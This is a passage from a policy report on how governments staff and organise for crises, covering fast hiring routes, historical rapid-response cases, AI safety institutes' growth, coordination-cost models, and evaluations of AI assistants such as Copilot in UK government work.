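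| Contract | A university or firm does the work with its own staff | Agreement on scope, price and ownership of the results |
| Advisory register | Officials call experts from a list | Very little, if the list has the right people |
| Reserve | Trained people leave their normal jobs when called | Release by their employers |

Suppose an attack damages the control systems of a national power grid. Officials could phone three control engineers from a register of experts and have advice the same day. A university laboratory could start tests within days if a draft contract already existed. Equipment makers could lend ten engineers for a month, once lawyers had settled what those engineers may tell their employers. Direct hiring would make sense only for people the government would still need the following year.

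Britain's nearest equivalent to direct hiring is appointment by exception, which lets a department fill some posts without open competition. In August 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) began publishing monthly figures on how long it takes to consider requests to use this route. Fast routes are useful only if managers know about them, and in the United States 26% of hiring managers did not know which hiring flexibilities they could use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024).

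### How long ordinary hiring takes

US federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than two years earlier, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. An epidemic that doubles every week would double 14 times in that period. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has a target of 80 days, according to the Government Accountability Office's inspector general.

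The Federation of American Scientists divides the average hiring time of 101 days into 55 days until the candidate accepts an offer and 46 more until the first day of work. An agency that chose its candidates instantly would still wait more than six weeks for them to start.

Hiring in the UK civil service took an average of 100 calendar days from the job advertisement, according to the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023). A year later, a written answer to Parliament gave much lower figures (Gould, 2024, *Civil Servants*). The median for each of the 17 main departments was between 25 and 69 days for most grades, and between 20 and 70 for senior staff. Hiring may have become faster, but the difference could also arise because a few very slow appointments can raise an average without changing the median, or because the two sources measure between different points in the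 process. In 2025, 45% of civil service job advertisements were open only to existing civil servants (Kaur, 2026, *Civil Servants*).

Vetting causes the longest delays for experts who have moved around the most. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, requires a criminal record check and a baseline clearance before anyone starts, and some posts require a higher clearance. A 2025 AISI advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required a clearance for which applicants needed at least two years of UK residence. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that such rules can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. A manager can reduce the delay by separating classified from unclassified work beforehand and giving new people the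 unclassified work while their higher clearance is pending.

Pay is harder to fix in an emergency, because a ministry that raises one salary may have to explain it to everyone else on the same grade. The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance to a normal salary. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* listed a top offer of £145,000 in September 2026, with a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. That is still low for the field. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the institute's founders had the most trouble persuading leading researchers to join, which they blamed on the prestige and learning opportunities at AI companies as well as the pay.

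### Four fast cases

| Case | Start | First clear result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Britain declares war, 3 September 1939 | First wartime breaks into the Enigma cipher, January 1940 | 4 months |
| Dollar-a-year executives | Industrial advisers appointed, May 1940 | Contract for a new tank factory, August 1940 | Under 3 months |
| National Defense Research Committee | President approves it, 12 June 1940 | Experimental radar detects buildings across a river, January 1941 | 7 months |
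| HealthCare.gov | Rescue team forms, October 2013 | Site works for most users, 1 December 2013 | About 6 weeks |

Someone else might choose a different first result, and repairing a website is a smaller job than developing a radar, so the cases are more useful for comparing how each government avoided the ordinary hiring process.

Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, did most of its early recruiting before the war. Alastair Denniston, who ran the codebreaking agency, had contacts at Oxford and Cambridge and drew up a list of academics who would come if war broke out. Some took short courses in advance. The mathematician Alan Turing reported for work on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war.

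Personal recommendations replaced much of the formal vetting. This was quick and found exceptional people, but it favoured those whom a small circle already knew, and it did not guarantee loyalty. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. He had been a civil servant since the 1930s, so stricter checks only on outsiders would not have caught him.

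Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation, proposed the National Defense Research Committee to President Roosevelt in June 1940 and got his approval at one short meeting. The committee left most of its experts at their universities and companies and signed contracts with those institutions, so scientists could start on military problems without becoming civil servants or waiting for new government laboratories. Its main radar laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that autumn and grew to nearly 4,000 people.

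Some of that speed was due to a British delegation that had arrived in September with the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact and powerful radar possible. The committee could pay for research but had little means of turning a working prototype into equipment for troops. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside a new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush also led. The new office could carry inventions further towards production and added medical research.

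The "dollar-a-year men" were executives who worked for the US government for a token dollar, because US law generally stops agencies from accepting free work. Many stayed on their companies' payrolls. Their main advantage was their contacts in industry. William Knudsen of General Motors, one of the best known, asked Chrysler to build tanks within weeks of joining the government, and the Army had a contract for the factory by August 1940. An official without such contacts would have had to survey the industry first.

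The HealthCare.gov team's task was the easiest to define. The US government's health insurance website opened on 1 October 2013 and failed almost at once. Six people enrolled on the first day. To fix it, the White House brought in Jeffrey Zients, a former businessman and budget official, and a small group of engineers, some from Google and other technology companies. Several of the engineers went on a contractor's payroll because they could not legally volunteer full-time.

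The outsiders found that nobody had a single display showing which parts of the site were slow or broken, so they built one. They then held short daily meetings at which engineers agreed what to fix next. Hundreds of contractors' staff were already working on the site and would presumably have repaired some of it anyway. But the outsiders gave them shared priorities, which may explain how so few newcomers made such a difference.

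### Building government expertise in AI

In June 2023 the UK's science and technology department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That month the investor Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the task force that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). He brought in outside experts by several routes at once. Yarin Gal joined as research director but kept his Oxford professorship, the founders of a non-profit came on secondment, and outside organisations such as ARC Evals partnered with the team.

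| Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 23 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 |
| July 2026 | More than 100 |

The second figure comes from Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the third from the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which uses the body's earlier name, and the last from DSIT's annual report (2026). Hogarth claimed a tenfold increase in expertise within 11 weeks, but he was adding up his researchers' years of experience, which is a poor measure of what they had produced. A better sign is that the team had tested an unreleased AI model by early 2024, about nine months after he arrived.

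The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Despite its growth, the institute still has delays. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

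AISI's US counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was recently renamed again, with the initials CAISSI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before Congress would double this, and that the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

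The centre has lacked stable leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

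The centre also has good researchers, but decision-makers can ignore their findings. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before export controls took the model offline, but that its findings had little influence on the administration's decision. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would be closer to the decisions. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, and it is difficult to see how outsiders could check, because the centre has stopped publishing its assessments.

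### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms across the federal government. OPM screens the applicants and sends agencies a shared list, so each agency does not have to repeat the screening. By mid-April 2026 it had shared just over 700 names, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

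The next stage was slower. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reports that about 200 people had been hired by May, but only about ten had started. About 60 were at work in June and about 500, half the goal, in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official said that veterans' preference, a legal advantage for former service members, had made hiring difficult.

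Central screening probably saved agencies time, but the candidates then joined 46-day queues that OPM had not shortened. A government copying the programme could start background checks when it puts a candidate on the list. It would waste some checks on people nobody hires, which seems a minor drawback in an emergency.

The programme is also small compared with recent staff losses. The federal government has lost a net 16,700 technology workers under the current administration, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Five hundred recruits would replace about 3% of them.

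### Why a register is not enough

Britain keeps a register of experts for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the register cover a broad range of emergencies and be refreshed through open calls for applications. The UK Government agreed to refresh it during 2026 but was more cautious about open calls, because officials would have to assess many applicants and then search a long list for the right person during a crisis.

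It also said that it could not rely on the register exclusively, given the breadth of possible emergencies. A little arithmetic supports this. Suppose a crisis needs eight specialisms and the register has a 90% chance of including someone suitable for each. If those chances are independent, the chance that it covers all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Officials therefore need a quick way to find experts who are missing from the list, such as asking those already on it whom they would call. This has the same weakness as Bletchley's recruitment, because people tend to recommend those they know. Preparing a wider register before a crisis partly corrects for this.

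Experts on a register also have other jobs. During a long emergency, the universities that employ them lose much of their time, usually without being paid for it. The UK government plans to review its terms for SAGE participants by 2027 and to set out when their employers may be compensated.

### Conflicts of interest

The best-informed outsiders often have a stake in the decision. MIT was the research committee's largest contractor, and its president sat on the committee. In January 1942, a Senate committee under Harry Truman attacked the dollar-a-year system, arguing that executives could not forget the companies that still paid them. Nelson replied that he needed these people and that many could not afford to live on a government salary, and the senators reluctantly gave way.

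Nelson tried to limit conflicts of interest by keeping executives out of decisions that directly affected their own companies. This could prevent the most obvious favours, but a steel executive who sets rules for all steelmakers still affects his employer. The 100 largest companies received about two-thirds of wartime contracts by value, though this does not prove favouritism, because they also owned most of the large factories.

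The Tech Force has revived a version of the arrangement. Managers from partner companies take unpaid leave to work for the government and keep company shares they have earned but do not yet fully own. FedScoop reports that the Justice Department has approved this. If a manager holds $2 million of such shares, a federal decision that raises their price by 5% is worth $100,000 to her. Such managers should at least stay out of decisions about their employers and close competitors, and the agency should publish their financial interests. The first of them was due to start in early June 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well the safeguards work.

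Britain's AI task force kept the normal conflict-of-interest rules, including the limits on jobs people may take after leaving. Experts consider those limits before joining, so slow or unpredictable rulings can put off good candidates. The Civil Service Commission now publishes how long it takes to process senior staff's applications to take such jobs, which should show whether the rules are causing delays.

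### Experts who don't know how government works

In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues wrote directly to Winston Churchill because a shortage of junior staff was holding up the work of some of Britain's best mathematicians. One section had stopped its night shifts for lack of people, which delayed the reading of naval messages by at least 12 hours a day. Churchill ordered his staff to meet their needs with extreme priority, and conditions improved. But experts can appeal to the prime minister only rarely, and most don't know how.

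A more dependable remedy is to pair the expert with an experienced official, as both vaccine task forces did. Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to direct the AI task force, and gave the civil servants much of the credit for its fast start. The official needs to start at the same time as the expert, because the team needs rooms, contracts, computers and permission to hire in its first weeks. If researchers are spending their days on purchase forms after a month, the team needs to hire another administrator before more researchers.

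### When the experts leave

After outside engineers helped rescue HealthCare.gov, the government set up the US Digital Service in 2014 to bring in more people like them, usually for two years with the option of two more. The service survived three changes of president, though the Trump administration renamed it the US DOGE Service. Some of its work has since ended, including Direct File, a free online tax service launched in 2024.

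Short terms attract people who would never take a permanent government job, but agencies have to keep replacing them. To maintain 1,000 people on two-year terms, with nobody staying on, the Tech Force would need about 42 new arrivals a month. Roughly 80 a month arrived between June and November 2026, so this looks achievable if agencies keep up that pace.

Agencies also lose working time when a post sits empty between appointees. Suppose each appointee serves two years and takes three months to become useful. If the agency starts looking for a successor only when she leaves, and hiring takes the average 101 days, it gets useful work from the post for 21 months in every 27, or 77% of the time. Starting the search 101 days before she leaves raises this to 88%.

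AISI took the other approach and turned the temporary team into a lasting institute with its own budget. This has kept the work going through a change of government and several changes of leader. Specialists can still leave for companies that pay more, so even a permanent body should have a second person who can do each specialist's job. A manager can test this by asking a colleague to repeat one of the specialist's recent analyses while the specialist is on holiday.

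## Choosing the size and structure of a crisis organisation

A government that can recruit quickly still has to decide how many people a crisis team can use. New members do some of the work but also take up their colleagues' time, and at some point each additional person may reduce how much the team gets done. That point depends largely on how the team divides its work.

### When extra people slow the work

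The best-known warning about adding staff is Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's book on managing software development, *The Mythical Man-Month*: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later" (quoted in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, 2016). The law concerns software projects that are already late, so it does not mean that large teams are always slower or that hiring early is a mistake.

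One reason is training. Suppose ten officials have ten days of work left on a compensation scheme for flood victims, or 100 person-days. Their director adds five people, each of whom takes up half of an experienced colleague's time while learning the job. The team then completes 7.5 person-days of work a day during training and 15 afterwards. If training takes t days, the team finishes after

(100 + 7.5t) / 15 days.

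With five days of training, the team finishes the scheme in 9.2 days, so the five newcomers save less than a day. With ten days of training, it finishes in 11.7 days, later than it would have without them. But if the director adds the same people when 30 days of work remain, the team finishes in 25 days even with ten days of training.

Some tasks also cannot be divided. More staff could not have shortened the two-month follow-up in the vaccine trials of 2020, for example.

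The third reason is that communication gets harder as a team grows. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950.

### A model of coordination cost

Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend keeping their work consistent with that of others. Suppose each person produces one unit of work a week when working alone, and each link uses up a fraction c of a unit. The team's output is then

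output = n − c × n(n − 1)/2.

Let c be 0.02. In a 50-hour week, that means each pair of colleagues spends half an hour talking.

| People | Possible links | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 19 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 |

Output peaks near 50 people. A 51st person would produce one unit but create 50 new links, which would use up that unit. At 100 people, everyone spends 49.5 hours a week talking to colleagues and half an hour working.

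If the same 100 people instead work in ten teams of ten, linked only through their leaders, and each link still reduces output by the same amount, each team produces 9.1 units, or 91 in total. The 45 links between leaders reduce this by 0.9, leaving an output of about 90.

The model exaggerates the damage because nobody in a large organisation keeps in touch with everyone else. One situation report can replace hundreds of conversations. If each person talks to only 20 colleagues however large the organisation becomes, 100 people produce 80 units, and output keeps rising as more people join.

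### Tests in software projects

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with teams of two to 1,711 people. When a team was twice as large, each member produced 22–30% less on average, after adjusting for two measures of how the programmers worked together.

Total output still rose, because a team with twice as many people, each producing 70–78% as much, produces 1.4 to 1.56 times as much in total. If the same pattern held through three doublings, a team of 80 would produce about three or four times as much as a team of ten. That is a small gain for eight times as many people, but it is far from the collapse that the simple model predicts. The study also found that the number of colleagues whose code a programmer edited stopped rising in teams of more than about 50, which supports the main objection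 to that model.

These figures compare teams of different sizes, so they do not show what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. The researchers also counted anyone who changed any code within a 42-week period as a team member. Large projects may attract more occasional contributors, which would lower the average without slowing anyone down.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* argues the opposite, that the output of open-source projects can grow faster than the number of contributors. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect weakened in teams of more than ten. Gote and colleagues think that poor data and unrepresentative samples explain much of the disagreement. Very small teams may also become more productive because their members help each other, while large teams become less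 so.

How people work together in a crisis team may matter more than how many there are. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person on GitHub. Adding two measures of collaboration raised this to nearly half. Output was much lower where programmers mostly edited other people's code. A crisis team could easily have the same problem if four officials keep redrafting one briefing, so each document should have one owner.

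### Where to draw the lines

Dividing 100 people into ten teams cuts the links between them from 4,950 to 495, but some of the lost links were useful. If the transport team changes an evacuation route, a driver who needs to warn a nurse must tell his leader, who tells the medical team's leader, who tells the nurse. That takes three conversations instead of one, and the message may change on the way.

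*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a result by the economist Jacques Crémer that an organisation should group its units so that exchanges between divisions are as predictable as possible. If a kitchen sends 500 meals to a shelter every day, the two can be in separate divisions and follow a timetable. Ambulances and clinics may need to change their plans together every hour, so they belong in the same division.

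A crisis organisation can group people by place or by function. A team for each town can more easily coordinate that town's buses, shelters and clinics, while a single national team for shelters can more easily make every shelter use the same registration form, which helps families find each other. A government should ask whether poor coordination within towns or inconsistency between them would do more harm.

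The Incident Command System (ICS), which American emergency services use, has a standard way to divide a growing response. FEMA's *Modular Organization* lets a supervisor with too many subordinates set up new teams, groups or larger units. If supervisors have too few, the organisation merges units or sends people home. It reviews its size before each new operational period. Responders also use plain English on the radio and standard names for equipment, so a crew from another state can join a unit without first learning its codes.

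ICS also recommends a span of control, which is the number of people or units who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven, with five as the ideal. The table applies three different spans to 125 responders.

| Span of control | Supervisors needed | Levels of supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 3 |
| 7 | 22 | 3 |

A narrow span of control gives each responder more of a supervisor's attention, but it requires many more supervisors, and a question may have to wait at five levels before it reaches the top.

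Five subordinates per supervisor is a rule of thumb, and FEMA tells supervisors to adjust it to the type of incident, the task and the hazards. In Garicano's model of hierarchies, the right number also depends on how many questions subordinates can settle themselves. Urgency may matter too. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) presents a model in which greater urgency tends to call for wider spans and fewer levels when specialisation brings large gains. It is therefore unwise to reorganise a team that is coping well just because its leader has eight subordinates.

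### How fast a hierarchy can process information

Some delay remains however many people an organisation employs. The economist Roy Radner showed this by treating managers as processors who can each handle only so much information at a time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals report how many beds they have free, and adding two numbers takes a minute. One person needs 999 minutes to find the total. If 500 people each add two numbers in the first minute, 500 subtotals remain, and after the second minute there are 250. The total is ready after ten minutes. Adding more people can't reduce that to nine, because each round can at best halve the list.

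Most of the gain comes from the first few helpers. If 32 people divide the list equally and then combine their totals in pairs, they finish in 36 minutes. Using 500 people instead saves only another 26 minutes.

For a given speed of processor, the minimum delay keeps growing as the problem grows. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "iron law of delay". He concludes that in a large organisation no single decision can efficiently use all the available information. Different people will have to make different decisions from different information, which is another argument for delegation.

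The best structure depends on whether the organisation wants one answer quickly or many answers regularly. Garicano and Prat illustrate this with a small example, which works as follows for four reports that each take an hour to read.

| Arrangement | Hours until the answer | Hours of work | Can start a new batch every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all four | 4 | 4 | 4 hours |
| Two people read two each, then one reads the other's summary | 3 | 5 | 3 hours |
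| Two people read two each, and a third reads both summaries | 4 | 6 | 2 hours |

In the second arrangement, Radner's fastest, the person in charge also reads raw reports, because she would otherwise spend two hours waiting for summaries. In larger versions, some subordinates skip a level and report straight to the top for the same reason. The third arrangement comes from Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, who assumed that new reports keep arriving. It looks like an ordinary pyramid, and it handles twice as many batches a day as one person working alone.

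One person answers six batches in 24 hours of work. Three people answer 12, but they need 72 hours of work between them, so each answers only four. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) therefore found that people in an efficient network delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves.

These results are proofs about models, and summarising flood reports is harder than adding numbers because a summary may leave out the fact that matters most. Still, the results suggest that a crisis leader should read some raw reports on the first night, when she needs one answer quickly, and switch to a regular pyramid once reports arrive all day. Later work that Garicano and Prat review favours fewer levels when conditions change quickly, because a complete summary is of little use if it is out of date.

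A hierarchy can also block more bad proposals, though it rejects more good ones too. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers judge independently. If two reviewers must both approve, 64% of good proposals and 4% of bad ones get through. If either can approve alone, the figures are 96% and 36%. Requiring both makes sense for irreversible actions, whereas a government that urgently needs ideas to try might let either approve.

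### Experiments with groups

Experiments can separate the effect of group size from other differences between teams. In Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, people identified animals in photographs from a national park in Mozambique. Some had trained on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart, and others on a wider range of animals. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work on antelope photographs alone or in pairs.

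In an experiment comparing individuals with pairs, pairs worked more slowly, whatever their training. On the hardest task, naming the species, people with antelope training who worked alone improved on their earlier accuracy by 40% on average, compared with 24% for pairs in which both had that training. But people without antelope training named species more accurately when paired with someone who had it. These results suggest letting experts work alone on routine cases and pairing them with newcomers where accuracy matters most. The experiment didn't test larger teams, so it provides little evidence about them.

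*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay et al., 2021) compared individuals and groups on tasks of varying complexity. A task was more complex if it had more parts and those parts depended more on each other (University of Pennsylvania, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*). Groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals, but only on complex tasks. For managers who want a workable solution in the least time, Almaatouq recommends giving complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently, as reported by MIT Sloan.

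The two experiments are consistent if discussion helps more when the parts of a task depend on each other. One photograph has little to do with the next, so a pair gains little from discussing them. Choosing where to send the last three helicopters, however, affects every other part of a rescue.

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) is the test closest to a real crisis. The researchers randomly assigned people recruited online to 47 teams of one to 32 members. Each team had an hour to map typhoon damage in the Philippines from 1,567 real Twitter messages. Members of teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier tasks. Even so, the largest teams did better than an equivalent number of people working independently, and about as well as the volunteers who mapped the real disaster.

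The output model predicts the opposite. With c at 0.02, 32 fully linked people should produce only 22 units, compared with 32 if they worked alone. The team members shared one map and one list of events, so they could see what others had done without asking. That may have reduced the effort needed to coordinate, and it also helped them avoid recording the same washed-out bridge twice. Only four teams of 32 were tested, for an hour each, so the results don't show whether the gain would last for weeks or continue at 300 people.

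### Cabinet size and government performance

In the 1950s, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed, half in jest, that a cabinet becomes ineffective once it has about 20 members. *To how many politicians should government be left?* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) tested this claim on 197 countries and territories, using cabinet sizes from November 2007. Most cabinets had between 13 and 20 members. Countries with larger cabinets tended to be poorer, less stable and worse governed, and those whose cabinets had more than 20 members fell below the world average on all four of the study's indicators.

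The correlations were very strong, at −0.88 for both human development and political stability, and −0.73 for government effectiveness. But the researchers first averaged all the countries with the same cabinet size, as *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008) describes, which hides the differences between those countries. If there were six countries at each size, a correlation of about −0.6 across individual countries would become −0.88 across the averages. Cabinet size would then explain 36% of the variation between countries, although the averages suggest 77%.

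Even a strong correlation would not show that large cabinets cause bad government. Instability may instead lead to large cabinets, because a prime minister may have to give ministries to many parties or ethnic groups to keep the peace. Klimek and colleagues describe outside groups pressing for seats. They checked that a country's area and population did not explain the result, but many other factors could. The human development indicator also includes life expectancy and literacy, which a cabinet can change only slowly. A better test would follow countries before and after they changed the size of their cabinets.

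The researchers also built a model in which each minister adopts a view if more than 60% of the colleagues he talks to share it. Groups of fewer than ten almost always reached consensus. From ten to about 20, each extra member raised the chance of lasting disagreement by 1.3 percentage points. Each member beyond that raised it by about half as much. The model offers a possible explanation for why large groups struggle to agree, but it doesn't support treating 20 as a safe limit, because the chance of disagreement rises faster just below 20 than above it.

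### Signs that an organisation has outgrown its structure

A manager can look for most of these signs in a week's calendars, messages and decision logs.

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The last ten arrivals have finished training, but the team completes no more work | Coordination takes up the time they added | Stop recruiting and divide the work into separate parts |
| Experienced staff spend most of their day briefing newcomers | People are arriving faster than the team can train them | Bring them in batches, with one trainer for each batch |
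| Questions wait for one supervisor while others have time to spare | Her span of control is too wide for her subordinates' questions | Appoint a deputy or move some subordinates |
| The same two teams keep passing questions through their leaders | The boundary runs through work that belongs together | Merge the teams or let their members talk directly |
| Two teams do the same job or give conflicting instructions | Nobody clearly owns the task | Name one owner and tell both teams |
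| Several supervisors have only one or two subordinates | The crisis has shrunk but the organisation has not | Merge units and release staff |

A single bad day can produce any of these, so the manager should check whether the pattern lasts for a week before reorganising. After each reorganisation, people must relearn whom to ask, and a team that changes its structure every few days may spend more time on that than it saves.

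## Using AI systems for analysis and decisions

The AI systems governments use are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text. They can read a hundred situation reports with little briefing, unlike a new colleague, so they seem to do the work of extra analysts without adding much coordination. They have made some paperwork faster, but there is much less evidence that they have made decisions faster or better.

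### What AI systems do at each stage

The most widely tested tool in British government is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It summarises documents and meetings, drafts text and searches files the user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial by 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024. Hodgkin and Durrant think language models are already useful in policy work across Whitehall.

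The public can also use GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. In the seven weeks after its quiet release on 26 March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions (Hargrove, 2026, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*), or about 300 a day. Survivors of the 2025 Texas floods called FEMA about 11,000 times a day, so a disaster would be a much harder test.

Other sources describe projects that the government had only announced at the time. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* lists tools from January 2025, including Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, and Redbox, which prepares briefings. A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a planned pilot of an assistant for job seekers, built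 with Anthropic. Specialists funded by Meta would also spend a year developing tools to help defence and security teams make decisions.

| Stage of the cycle | What an AI system can do | British example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Find damage in images and video | Models to help councils rank repairs, announced January 2026 |
| Analysis | Summarise reports and search records | Copilot, in use |
| Options | Draft briefings and proposals | Copilot, in use; Redbox, announced January 2025 |
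| Choice and authorisation | Compare a plan's assumptions with the latest facts | Ministers and officials decide |
| Action | Answer routine questions within set rules | GOV.UK Chat, in use |
| Feedback | Sort thousands of comments | Consult, announced January 2025 |

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. Access to the platform does not show that agencies use the models for important decisions. In Australia, more than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation of a Copilot trial, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. They worried about becoming dependent on one supplier and found the benefits limited to certain features and tasks.

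An AI system can search only the records that officials have kept and given it access to. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that poor management of institutional knowledge was one of policymakers' biggest difficulties. A ministry with scattered files may therefore gain more at first from organizing them than from using a better model.

### What the evaluations measured

| Evaluation | Design | Main result |
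|---|---|---|
| Cross-government trial, 2024 | Survey of users with 7,115 replies | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' own estimates |
| Business department, 2024 | About 300 diaries, plus interviews and observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Work and pensions department, 2024–25 | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day saved |
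| Central Bank of Ireland | Randomised trial with 143 staff | Large gains possible, depending on the task |

The 26-minute figure in the first row comes from asking people to choose a range for the time they saved. The evaluators used the midpoint of each range, except that they counted the top one, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. About 36% of the people with licences replied. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average would have been nine minutes, but that is probably too low because about 80% of licence holders were using the tool. The evaluation had no comparison group. Ministers nonetheless called the methodology "robust" in a statement to UK Parliament (2025), and the press release, UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, scaled the estimate up to a full year.

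Two of the trial's less publicised findings matter more in a crisis. Policy teams struggled when their sources contained conflicting opinions, as crisis papers usually do. Middle-grade civil servants also reported more benefits than senior ones, although senior staff most often run short of time.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured time savings more carefully. It subtracted the time people spent on output they never used and on tasks they did only because they had the tool, which cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours.

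Six people with Copilot and five without it also did sample tasks under observation. The Copilot users summarised reports faster (under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42) and more accurately. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel (25 minutes, compared with 21) and did it worse, even though diary-keepers believed the tool saved them time on data analysis. Eleven people spread over four tasks are far too few for firm conclusions, but the mismatch between the diaries and the observed times is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

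The business department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without the tool noticed no improvement in those who had it. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk.

The newest of the government studies, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared users with non-users in similar grades and business areas. This makes its estimate of 19 minutes saved a day more believable than the earlier survey's 26. But the savings were still self-reported, and licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may already have been keener on technology.

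Randomly assigning people to use AI avoids the bias that arises when keen volunteers choose to use it. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes one such trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, in which participants had to understand documents and analyse data. The trial found that AI can significantly boost performance, but that the gain depends on the task. The AI Security Institute has designed a randomised trial of general office tasks to avoid the same bias.

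These trials tested tools from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved considerably since, so the results may understate what current systems can do. The trials also did not measure how long a decision took from start to finish. Finishing a briefing three hours earlier helps only if someone is free to act on it then. A ministry could test this by letting staff use the tool on a random half of a set of similar questions, then using its decision log to compare how long each half took to reach a decision. Reviewers could grade the papers without knowing which ones were prepared with the tool.

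### The hours that faster drafting cannot remove

Assume that five of the seven hours in COBR's timetable are for gathering information and drafting, and two are for discussion and approval. If an AI system makes the first part s times faster, the cycle takes

2 + 5/s hours.

| Speed of gathering and drafting | Time it takes | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 6% less time, or 26 minutes of a 7.4-hour day | 4.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
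| 3.3 times faster, as in the observed report summaries | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 times faster | 0.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Instant | None | 2 hours |

Making the analysis instant instead of ten times faster saves half an hour. Ministers could save as much time by cutting a one-hour meeting to 30 minutes. If officials need an hour to check the AI system's work against its sources, the 2.5-hour cycle becomes 3.5 hours.

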